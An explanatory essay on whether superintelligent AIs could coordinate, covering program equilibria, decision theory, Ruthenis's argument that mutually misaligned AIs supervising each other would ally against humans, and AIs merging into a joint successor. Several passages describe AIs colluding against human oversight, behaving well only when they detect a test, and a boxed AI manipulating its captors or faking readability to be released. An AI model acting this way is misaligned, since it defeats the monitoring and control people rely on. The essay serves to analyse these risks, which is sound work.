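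A finite search can still take too long to be practical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10 to the power of 130 strings of 100 characters, far too many for a program to try one by one. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues did not run their programs but proved what the searches would find. A superintelligence would presumably search more cleverly. It could also attach a proof to its own code, so that its partner would only have to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one. The difficulty would then be designing an agent about which a short proof exists.

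Limits on proof length cause a further problem for programs like PrudentBot. Its second test requires a proof that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the limit on that search. How much longer depends on an unsolved problem in logic, though mutual cooperation between FairBots does not depend on the answer.

### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

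An agent that cannot prove what its opponent will do could instead run the opponent's program. If both programs do this, neither finishes, because each run starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would act against it, and copies that action.

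Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.05. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, but at each level the program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running the other. The chain ends after 20 runs on average, always with a program that cooperates. Each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

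Against this program, a player who always defects earns 5 in one game out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. The program itself averages 0.95 against a constant defector, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. A smaller ε reduces that loss but lengthens the chain, to an average of 100 runs if ε is 0.01. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times as one weakness of the approach, and they would matter if each run meant running a superintelligence.

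An agent can run another agent's program without understanding it, which is a major advantage. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but a simulation-based program can deal with opponents that are hard to interpret.

### The folk theorem for program games

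Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result for games with any number of players and actions. His program contains a strategy for each player and a punishment for each player who deviates. If all the submitted programs match, each player follows the agreed strategy. If one player submits a different program, the other programs choose the actions that minimize the best payoff that player can get, which is called the player's minimax payoff. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their minimax payoff can be a program equilibrium. This is a folk theorem, named after similar results about repeated games that circulated among game theorists before anyone published them.

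In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because the best reply to defection is to defect. Mutual cooperation passes the test of giving each player at least that much, but so do many other outcomes. Suppose that A's program always cooperates while B's cooperates 40 per cent of the time, and that each switches to defection if the other player submits anything else. A earns 1.2 on average and B earns 4.2. B is openly exploiting A, but A would earn only 1 by refusing. The arrangement is also Pareto efficient. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because a player who faces DefectBot gains nothing by submitting a cleverer program.

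Dividing resources works the same way. In the earlier example of two AIs that could fight over a prize, both preferred a split to fighting if it gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. If war is the worst that each can inflict on the other, each of those splits can be a program equilibrium. Transparency therefore helps a great deal with making terms binding (premise 4) but hardly at all with settling them (premise 3). Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in more complicated games the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot leave a coordination or bargaining problem, and that their work gives no insight into how to resolve it.

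Larger groups add difficulties. Program equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by switching programs alone, so two AIs out of twenty might still gain by switching together. Oesterheld's program also fails with more than two players. In a game with twenty players and an ε of 0.05, each run would start 18 more on average, and the total would grow without limit. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this growth, but if that opponent defects, the simulation may not show whether it broke the agreement or was punishing another player who had.

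Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation there will be, so all the branches stop, and each program has access to the whole history of who defected first. Simulation-based programs can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, they cannot sustain some outcomes that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. AIs that can communicate should find it easy to agree on a public source of random numbers, so the need for one looks like a minor obstacle.

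### Partial transparency

Real agents are likely to understand each other's workings only partly. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with a prisoner's dilemma played by eight simple programs. Each program receives a signal about its opponent and estimates how likely it is to be facing each of the eight. It cooperates if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with under full information is high enough. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

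Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8 before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 0.48. For programs that required a probability of only 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 or lower, depending on the type of signal. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

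Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. This suggests that cooperation can prevail once it is possible, but the finding is narrow. It depends on which programs are included. In a variant with ten programs and full transparency, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. The simulations also modelled large populations in which successful programs multiply, rather than a few superintelligences settling their affairs once. The payoffs for mutual cooperation were fixed and equal, so the programs did not have to settle who would get the larger share.

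Their most useful result for the coordination argument covers the case where A can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to B. B's program then cannot reward A for cooperating or punish it for defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, A therefore defects in every equilibrium in which the players do not choose their programs at random, and B can do no better than to defect as well. One unreadable player is enough to prevent cooperation, even if it can read the other perfectly. Knowing a great deal about A does not help B unless that knowledge reveals whether A will defect.

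### Whether a neural network can be read

Modern AIs are neural networks whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights set by training, rather than short programs with a readable rule for when to cooperate. Critics of the coordination argument compare handing over those weights to giving a negotiating partner a scan of one's brain, which might be perfectly accurate and still not show whether the person will keep a promise.

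In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) answer part of this objection by showing that the basic effect does not require logical proofs. In their model, each player chooses a number, and a player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, with a strength γ, on the opponent's. Each player gradually adjusts its number to increase its own payoff. For the payoffs used here, players who start out cooperating half the time drift towards defection if γ is below 3/7 and towards cooperation if it is above. Near the starting point, the opponent's cooperation adds 3.5 to a player's payoff, while the player's own cooperation subtracts 1.5. Cooperating more therefore raises a player's payoff if it increases the opponent's cooperation by more than 1.5/3.5, or 3/7, as much.

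The same threshold holds when a small neural network links the numbers to the actions. But the network did not reliably learn to respond to the opponent from scratch, and cooperation emerged reliably only when that response started out strong enough. Todorov and colleagues also assume that players have full access to one another's parameters, and their model builds in the effect of those parameters on the opponent, so it does not show that one network could work out what another will do. Apart from tests of language models such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the research studies systems very different from superintelligences.

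Simulating a network avoids the need to understand it, but the simulated agent may behave differently if it knows it is being simulated. Cooper and colleagues design their programs so that a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation. A superintelligence might be able to tell, and could then cooperate when another AI was testing it and defect in the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues argue more generally that testing deters betrayal only if the tested agent cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction.

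Defenders reply that human difficulties with neural networks are a poor guide to what superintelligences could do, since superintelligences would be far better than people at interpreting networks. This is a reasonable inference, but they might still be unable to read another superintelligence, whose network would be far more complex than today's and which might be trying to mislead them. The reply depends on the ability to interpret minds growing faster than the ability of minds to be complicated or deceptive, and nobody knows whether it does. It also depends on each AI being able to read the other, even when a weaker AI has to verify a stronger one.

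Defenders of the argument don't need the agents to read each other's code perfectly, though. Suppose that B would detect any plan of A's to defect, while A is unsure whether B is a genuine conditional cooperator or a defector in disguise. If A submits a cooperative program, it earns 3 with a genuine cooperator and 0 with a defector. If A plans to defect, it earns 1 either way. A therefore does better to cooperate if it is more than one-third sure that B is genuine. If betrayal left A with −20 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 91 per cent sure. An AI that could lose everything would therefore need more than a good guess about the other's intentions.

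The AIs may also have some control over how readable they are. An AI that intends to keep an agreement benefits from being easy to verify, and its partner can treat a refusal to become more readable as a warning. If superintelligences can redesign themselves to be more readable, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they would not have to decipher the tangled networks that training produced. But each would have to verify that the readable program actually controlled the other's behavior, and that the other was not keeping a hidden copy of its old network.

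## Coordination without communication through similar reasoning

FairBot and its relatives cooperate because each program can read the other's code. Some defenders of the coordination argument think superintelligences could cooperate without reading each other's code. On this view, they would reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices by working out its own. If that is right, preventing AIs from communicating would not stop them from acting together.

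### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose someone copies an AI exactly, puts the two copies in identical rooms and has them play the prisoner's dilemma once. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before. Each copy cares only about its own payoff, and neither can see what the other does.

Because the copies run the same program on the same input, they will make the same choice, so each will get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. That looks like a good reason to cooperate, but the usual argument for defecting still applies, because nothing one copy does can affect the other.

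Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two agents who know each other to be rational should cooperate, as LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) note. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, also argued for cooperation, even between players who are not copies of each other. He reasoned that if reasoning alone determines what to do in a symmetric game, it must lead every rational player to the same choice, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect, and each prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they take this into account and rely on one another to do so.

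He denied that this involves any mysterious influence. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 also changes her mind about what the other pupils wrote, but their papers stay the same.

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and he used that choice against all nineteen others, with the payoffs in dollars. Each would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had reasons other than his. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in a magazine as a defector.

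Several of the defectors in 1983 gave nearly the same argument, that defecting pays more whatever the others do. Similar reasoning can therefore lead to matching choices that aren't cooperative, although twenty people are weak evidence about superintelligences.

### Causal, evidential and logical decision theories

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should evaluate its options when its choice is evidence about something it cannot affect. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) describes the two main positions. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that gives it the best distribution over outcomes. Under causal decision theory, it should do the same while holding fixed everything outside its control.

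A causal agent treats the other player's choice as fixed, even if it doesn't know what that choice is. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so a causal agent defects even against its own copy.

An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player chose. If m is the probability that the two choices match, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m. Cooperating is therefore better if 3m > 5 − 4m, or m > 5/7 (about 71 per cent). At 80 per cent, for example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

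The 5/7 threshold assumes that the other player is equally likely to match the agent's choice whether the agent cooperates or defects. If the other player would cooperate half the time even when the agent defects, defecting is worth 3, which is as much as the agent could get by cooperating with a player certain to match it. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only if the agent regards its own defection as strong evidence that the other will defect. A heavier loss from betrayal raises the threshold here too. If a betrayed cooperator gets −20, the threshold is 25/27, or about 93 per cent.

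Logical decision theories offer a third approach. An agent that follows one chooses as if its decision also determined the result of the same reasoning, or sufficiently similar reasoning, wherever it takes place. Yudkowsky and Soares developed a version called functional decision theory. In the closely related updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning the details of its own situation.

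| Theory | What the agent considers | Choice against an exact copy | Choice if a match is 80 per cent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The effects of its act, with the other's choice held fixed | Defects | Defects |
| Evidential | What its act indicates about the other's choice | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Functional | What follows if its decision procedure gives a certain output | Cooperates | Cooperates if the match comes from a shared procedure |
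| Updateless | Which policy would have looked best beforehand | Cooperates | Cooperates if the policy would make the other cooperate often enough |

The last column separates functional from evidential decision theory. Suppose two AIs tend to make the same choice only because a training fault gave both the same impulse. An evidential agent could still count its own choice as evidence about the other's, but a functional agent would not, because its reasoning has no bearing on the other's impulse.

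### Disputes about the theories

Defenders of causal decision theory object that an evidential agent cooperates to get good news about its copy, even though cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Critics have therefore compared evidential agents to ostriches. Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that this criticism is right. To work out how much it would get from an act, an agent need only consider the worlds in which it performs that act, and in those worlds its copy performs it too.

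Functional decision theory has its own difficulty because it requires an AI to suppose something impossible. An AI whose procedure outputs "cooperate" has to consider what would follow if it output "defect", but the output of a fixed procedure is a mathematical fact. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that there is no determinate answer to how other mathematical facts would differ if one of them did. Defenders say that causal decision theory also requires impossible suppositions. The essay argues that those are far less troublesome, because an agent using causal decision theory supposes changes only in what depends causally on its act.

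Soares grants that the theory is unfinished. He uses "logical decision theory" to mean whatever the correct, fully specified theory of this kind turns out to be, and he lists an account of these suppositions among the parts still missing.

It is also unclear when two agents count as running the same procedure. The researcher Johannes Treutlein points out that two fully specified algorithms are either logically identical or not, so intermediate degrees of correlation come from uncertainty about the algorithms and the situations they are in. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares suggests that an agent can reduce a problem to a simple, abstract form before deciding. Nobody else has a person's exact train of thought, but other agents could well run the same simple procedure for a simple problem. This reasoning applies better to a choice between two buttons than to a decision about how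 to take over a planet and divide its resources.

Academic philosophers have been slow to accept functional decision theory. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He then published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has struggled in academic philosophy and why he thinks it is wrong.

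Agents that read each other's code can cooperate without relying on the disputed decision theories. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory would want to submit a program like FairBot, because its choice of program affects what the other program does. It has no such reason to cooperate with an agent that never observes it. To cooperate without communication, superintelligences would therefore need to accept one of the disputed theories, or at least act as if it were true.

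### Ruthenis's convergence argument

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) gives the clearest argument that superintelligences would reason alike. In its scenario, humans set several misaligned AIs to supervise one another and keep them from making deals. The argument has five steps.

1. Superintelligences adopt better methods of reasoning, because otherwise they would not be superintelligent.
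2. Better methods are more alike. Biased thinkers are each biased in their own way, but for any situation and set of goals there is a correct action, and deciding well means predicting which action that is. As there is only one world to predict, good methods converge and may end up equivalent.
3. Each superintelligence can therefore predict the others by consulting its own reasoning.
4. Each can in a sense choose for all of them, as an agent can for its identical copy.
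5. They would do better by conspiring against humans and sharing the gains honestly than by informing on one another. Each decides to do so, knowing that the rest will decide the same.

The AIs adopt similar methods in order to reason well, and the ability to coordinate is a side effect. Humans are left out because they don't share these methods and cannot model the AIs.

Ruthenis compares the AIs to two criminals who know each other so well that they give matching details of an unrehearsed alibi when questioned separately. A third criminal, whom they hardly know, tells a different story, and his stands out as a lie, although the other two didn't mean to harm him.

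Ruthenis considers this argument plausible but unnecessary. He puts more weight on how much faster the AIs could negotiate with one another, and uses rival colonial powers as an illustration.

### Whether similar methods produce matching choices

The claim that good methods converge is most convincing for questions of fact. Two superintelligences that estimate the mass of the same planet should get almost the same answer. But the correct action that Ruthenis describes depends on the agent's situation and goals. Two perfect chess players, for example, would agree about every position and still try to beat each other because their goals conflict.

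It is less clear that superintelligences would converge on a decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that agents who maximise expected utility as calculated by evidential or logical decision theories will not necessarily acquire more resources than others, so competition might not favour them. A commenter on Soares's work suggested that agents could also differ permanently in how readily they regard others as reasoning like themselves. One might count anything that reasons roughly as it does, and another only near-exact copies of itself. If neither is making a mistake, more intelligence would not make them agree. And if all superintelligences converged on causal decision theory, each would correctly predict that the others would inform on it.

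The step from predicting another AI's choice to choosing for both is even weaker, because an AI can predict a choice without influencing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, if an AI learns that the other will cooperate, and the evidence is independent of its own choice, it does best to defect. Its choice can settle both decisions only if the other's decision comes from the same reasoning and that reasoning leads both to the same act.

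Similar reasoning may not lead two superintelligences to the same choice if one is stronger. Suppose that A would get 2 instead of 1 if both defected, because it would do better in a fight. Its threshold for cooperating rises from 5/7 to 5/6, or about 83 per cent, while B's stays at about 71 per cent. If both use the same method and estimate the chance of a match at 80 per cent, B cooperates and A defects. If B can follow A's reasoning, it will predict this and defect as well.

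An updateless agent might avoid the problem by following the policy it would have chosen before it knew whether it would be A or B. This is easiest to imagine for two copies that start out identical and then receive different roles. AIs with different goals may never have shared such a starting point, so each would have to decide how far back to imagine making the choice and whose goals to count in making it.

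Differences in information can also make coordination fail. Two superintelligences could each choose well, given what they know, and still end up fighting. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* makes the underlying point in reply to the idea that very intelligent agents would avoid fighting because it is wasteful. It argues that a strategy can be the best one available under uncertainty and still turn out badly.

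### Choosing among several ways to cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma has only one symmetric way to cooperate, but Hofstadter's own Platonia dilemma has no such obvious solution. Each of twenty people can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. If two or more send one, nobody gets anything. They cannot communicate or share the money. If they all reason alike to a definite answer, either all of them send a telegram or none does, and nobody wins the money.

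The best they can do is each send a telegram with probability 1/20. The probability that exactly one does is then 0.95 to the nineteenth power, or about 38 per cent. Perfectly superrational players therefore still lose the prize more than 60 per cent of the time, although a single message naming the winner would have been enough to secure it.

A conspiracy against humans would involve many choices like this. The AIs would have to agree on when to act, who does what, and what share each gets. In the earlier example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Equal shares are an obvious division, but they would give A only 0.5, which is what it expects from fighting. Shares that follow the odds, 0.6 and 0.4, are just as obvious and leave both better off than fighting would. A might expect this division while B expects equal shares.

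Ruthenis's criminals can settle on the same café because they have a history together. Superintelligences might have a similar shared background if their developers trained them on much the same human writing, which is full of conventions about fair shares and natural moments to act. That could help a good deal, but they would have it because of how they happened to be trained, not because they reason better, and humans would know the same conventions.

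Even when everyone can see which outcome is best, doubt about what others will do can prevent it. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Pressing it pays $100 for certain. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is worth more on average than pressing only if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that none of the other nineteen will press. If each of them independently has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pressing, it is sensible to press.

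Hofstadter worried about what he called reverberant doubt, in which a player notices a slight hesitation in herself, infers that the others are hesitating too, and so has more reason to press the button. Sharp logicians may reach that point sooner than amiable, slower thinkers. A plot that a single informer could ruin has the same structure, and the more alike the plotters are, the more each can infer about the others from its own doubts.

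### Agents that only seem to reason alike

An AI could also convince the others that it reasons as they do, then defect when they cooperate and collect 5. Ruthenis replies that if this trick worked, all the AIs would discover it, none could trust another, and all would be worse off. Each would therefore see that planning to betray is a bad procedure and replace it with real cooperation, knowing that the rest would do the same.

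The reply works among AIs that share a procedure, but whether they would share one is in dispute. An AI that knows it differs from the others in some hidden way has no reason to think they would mirror its betrayal. The others cannot rule out that an AI is like this if they know only that it is highly intelligent. In an early online discussion of these theories, one defender thought an agent might be able to defect alone and predictably get away with it if it did so for unusual reasons.

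### Soares on why humans would not benefit

In "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" (2022), Soares argued against the hope that a paperclip maximiser following logical decision theory might leave humanity a few stars, since such agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent does.

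Soares considers a case in which people have a paperclip maximiser in a box and want half the universe in return for releasing it. He expects the AI simply to manipulate them, but also asks what would happen if it could not. The AI has a reason to keep its word only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. People who cannot read its mind might guess that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is better than anything the next AI is likely to offer. But they would make the same guess about an AI that meant to cheat, so cheating does not reduce the AI's chance of release and gets it twice as many paperclips.

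An AI that would keep the deal has a strong incentive to make itself readable to humans, but Soares thinks it has an even stronger incentive to fake this. He adds that people who understood minds well enough to tell the difference could probably build an aligned AI, so they would not need the deal. Competition between developers makes the problem worse, since the next AI in line could offer the boxed one better terms than humans could.

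One commenter accepted this reasoning for large shares of the universe but not for very small ones, between a millionth and a trillionth. Soares had already argued that even a single star system, which he put at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, could be made into a lot of paperclips. To justify keeping it for itself, the AI would have to believe that the chance of humans having been able to detect its betrayal was no higher than about the chance of 80 coin tosses all landing heads. He thought a superintelligence could become that confident by studying how people work. The commenter also warned that an AI willing to give humans so little might still kill a great many of them while taking over.

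Another commenter saw some hope in updateless decision theory. An AI that chose its policy as if it did not yet know its values might set something aside for the values it could have had, including human ones. The commenter thought this was the most plausible way for the theory to help people, but not a likely one. Noosphere89, a LessWrong user, also disagreed with Soares, and hoped that AI would develop slowly enough and become interpretable enough for people to benefit.

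A third commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had once seemed to think humans could cooperate with such an agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, unless they wrongly expected it to defect. Yudkowsky said he had not had humans in mind. Another participant answered that humanity is in the position of the rock, because its decision to build a superintelligence does not depend on how the superintelligence will treat people.

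Soares's condition also applies to dealings between AIs. A superintelligence that merely guesses that another one reasons as it does would cooperate with cheats as well as honest partners, and a cheat could exploit it just as the paperclip maximiser exploits its captors. To avoid this, it needs evidence about how the other reasons. Two copies of one AI have that evidence if they know they are copies. Superintelligences with different makers and goals would have to get it by examining each other, and then they would no longer be coordinating on similarity alone.

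## Merging several AIs into one

Two superintelligences with different makers and goals may not reason alike, and each may find the other's mind too complex or too well disguised to understand. They could avoid much of this difficulty by merging. They would build a joint successor, give it everything they own and shut down, so neither would be left to break the agreement.

### Trade or merge

The idea began with a comparison to companies. In his 2008 post, Dai observed that two corporations that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the ongoing losses an owner suffers because managers and employees have aims of their own.

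Dai thought that merging would be much more attractive to AIs. Two of them could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and assets to it. They would need to check only once, while building it, that it would maximise the agreed function. After that, it would have no aims of its own to keep in check, whereas trade would keep using as many resources as before. He therefore thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into a singleton.

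He also expected it to be much easier to verify a new AI during construction than to prove what code an existing AI is running. That seems right, since an existing AI could show its partner a false copy of its code, while two builders who have both inspected every part know what they built. But they must also know what the program will do, and a large neural network would be just as hard to interpret if they built it together.

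Dai suggested that minds that cannot merge could each modify themselves to maximise the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that all of them had done so. The resulting groups could keep combining until only two were left. No one would then remain to act as the third party, so the process might stop one step short of a singleton.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He now treated merging as one way AIs could coordinate, and expected them to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can.

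### The procedure and the risk of sabotage

In an online discussion of Dai's idea, one defender set out how a merger might go.

1. The AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. The originals shut down, and the successor pursues their combined goals.

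The defender argued that neither AI would have to prove that it was rational or honest, because they could arrange the process so that any deviation helped the other side. A sceptic replied that an AI could cheat at the last step by staying switched on while its partner shut down. The sceptic added, from experience in business, that almost every deal involves some cheating, and that it takes a new form each time. The defender answered that an AI could devise a very secure process without humans working it out first.

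That answer asks for a good deal of trust, but the gradual transfer in step 3 does give some protection. Suppose each AI starts with 50 units of resources, they take turns to hand over one unit at a time, and strength is proportional to resources. An AI that stops paying has cheated its partner of one unit at most. Once each has handed over 17, the successor holds 34 and is stronger than either original, which has 33 left. Once each has handed over more than 25, it is stronger than both together. By the time the originals are due to shut down, neither is strong enough to gain much by refusing. (This assumes that neither has hidden a copy of itself elsewhere.)

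The same arrangement makes a flaw in the successor disastrous. If A has secretly built in a preference for its own goals, B may discover this only when the successor already controls nearly everything. Each AI therefore has to be satisfied with the design before the transfer begins, but a stronger AI might be able to hide a flaw from a weaker one. The weaker AI could insist on a design simple enough for it to check. This might make the successor less capable, but its builders could let it improve itself later if they were sure its goals would survive the improvements.

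### Adding up the goals

Dai's weighted average has a firm basis in mathematics. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how an agent should act on behalf of two parties with different utility functions. The parties choose a policy for it, which is a rule for what it will do after every possible history of observations and actions. Critch and Russell showed that a policy is Pareto efficient if and only if there are weights w_A and w_B, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, for which the policy maximises

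w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B].

Here E_A[U_A] is the utility that A expects from the policy, judged by A's own beliefs, and E_B[U_B] is the same for B. (Weights of zero need some care, because an agent that ignores B entirely might harm B for nobody's benefit.)

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake that a robot has to divide between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half of it at 20 and none of it at 0. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, giving her the whole cake scores 30w, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w), and halving it scores 20. Halving it scores highest when w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 Alice gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does.

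In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the utilities that the two parties expect from it. If the agent can also choose between policies at random, with any odds, every point on the line between two policies is available, so the points fill a shape without dents. When a straight line slides across this shape towards higher utility for both parties, the last points it touches are efficient, and its slope gives the ratio of the weights. Every efficient point is among the last points touched by some such line.

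The result requires the agent to remember everything it has observed and done, and to be able to pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. The two parties must also have common knowledge of the chosen policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

When the parties share the same beliefs, E_A and E_B are the same, and the formula reduces to the expected value of w_A U_A + w_B U_B, a single utility function with fixed weights. The economist John Harsanyi had already arrived at this form in a theorem about combining the interests of a group's members, and Critch and Russell recover it as a special case. The claim that the AIs become one agent then has a precise meaning, which is that their successor would behave like an ordinary utility maximiser that a single designer had given this function from the start.

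The theorem does not determine the weights, so the AIs would have to bargain over them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a policy that maximises A's utility without regard for B is efficient. B would never agree to it, though. In the earlier example of a prize worth 1, A expected 0.5 from war and B expected 0.3, so each would reject a merger that gave it less. The AIs would also have to agree on a scale for their utilities. If A's run from 0 to 10 and B's from 0 to 1,000, equal weights heavily favour B.

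### When a weighted sum is not enough

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai described cases in which rational AIs would refuse to merge into a successor of this kind (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). In one case, an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

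Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI merged into a successor that maximised the sum of their utilities. The successor would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If it had a 95 per cent chance of making enough paperclips and a 94 per cent chance of making enough staples, it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would refuse to merge if it knew these figures beforehand. It would want a successor that gave each goal an even chance of being pursued, but a standard utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

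The two AIs can solve this by tossing the coin before they build the successor and giving the successor only the winner's goal. The paperclip AI then has a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 47 per cent chance. If one AI is stronger, they can use a biased coin. Critch and Russell's conditions allow this sort of random choice, but the AIs have to trust the coin.

AIs with linear utility functions face the same problem when they divide resources. If two of them merge with equal weights and have 100 galaxies, every division of the galaxies has the same total value to the successor. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, the first AI's goal gets all 100. No weights make a 60–40 division uniquely best. The AIs could again hold a lottery, this time with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Critch suggests altering the utility functions very slightly, so that each additional galaxy is worth a little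 less than the last and the weights determine a definite division. No alteration is needed if returns already diminish strongly. For example, if each AI valued its share at the square root of its size, weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 would produce the 60–40 division.

Dai's other case concerns AIs that disagree about facts. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of its guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. Acting separately, each would try its guess, for an expected value of 2.7. Dai originally proposed that the successor average the AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. Such a successor would give each guess a 45 per cent chance of being right, for an expected value of only 1.35. It would spend the dollar on the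 alternative, worth 2, so both AIs would expect to lose by merging.

### Shifting the weights

Critch's result applies to disagreements like this one. An efficient successor judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, not by an average of the parties' beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the party that better predicted what the successor observes. Each party's weight at any point is proportional to its original weight multiplied by the probability it had assigned to everything the successor has since observed.

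Suppose A and B merge with equal weights. A thinks an event has a 0.9 chance of happening, and B thinks it has a 0.3 chance. If it happens, A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it doesn't, the weights become proportional to 0.05 and 0.35. Scaling each pair to add up to 1 gives the new weights.

| | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| At the merger | 0.5 | 0.5 |
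| If the event happens | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| If it does not happen | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Both AIs like this arrangement in advance. A expects its weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. B expects its own weight to average 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, also about 0.69. Each expects to gain influence from the other. They have in effect made a bet, and as long as they could make another bet that both would like, their agreement is not yet efficient.

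The cake example shows why fixed weights are not enough. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27. Halving the cake gives them 20 each. Critch and Russell prove that with any fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27. With shifting weights that start equal, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and lowers Bob's to 0.1, so Alice gets all of it. In the safe example, a successor with shifting weights would try both guesses and favour whichever AI turned out to be right.

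The arithmetic looks like Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising beliefs in light of evidence, but the successor is settling a bet, not learning whose goals are better. The resulting shifts in influence can be very large. If A and B each repeat their forecast for a second event and both events happen, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After ten such events, A's weight is 59,049 times B's. A party that had assigned no chance to something that then happened would lose all its influence.

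B would regret the bargain by then. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled. A full merger removes this worry because the original B no longer exists and cannot back out. If the parties survive and keep some control over the agent, the theorem does not apply, and Critch and Russell leave that case to later work.

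Shifting weights also make sense only if the parties have finished learning from each other. If A suspects that B has seen something relevant, A should revise its forecast before it bets, or offer B some weight in exchange for the information. Critch had no efficient procedure for such trades. He also left open how to make the parties report their beliefs and goals honestly, when an AI could exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Superintelligences that pooled all their evidence might have few disagreements left to bet on, in which case their weights would stay nearly fixed, as in Harsanyi's case.

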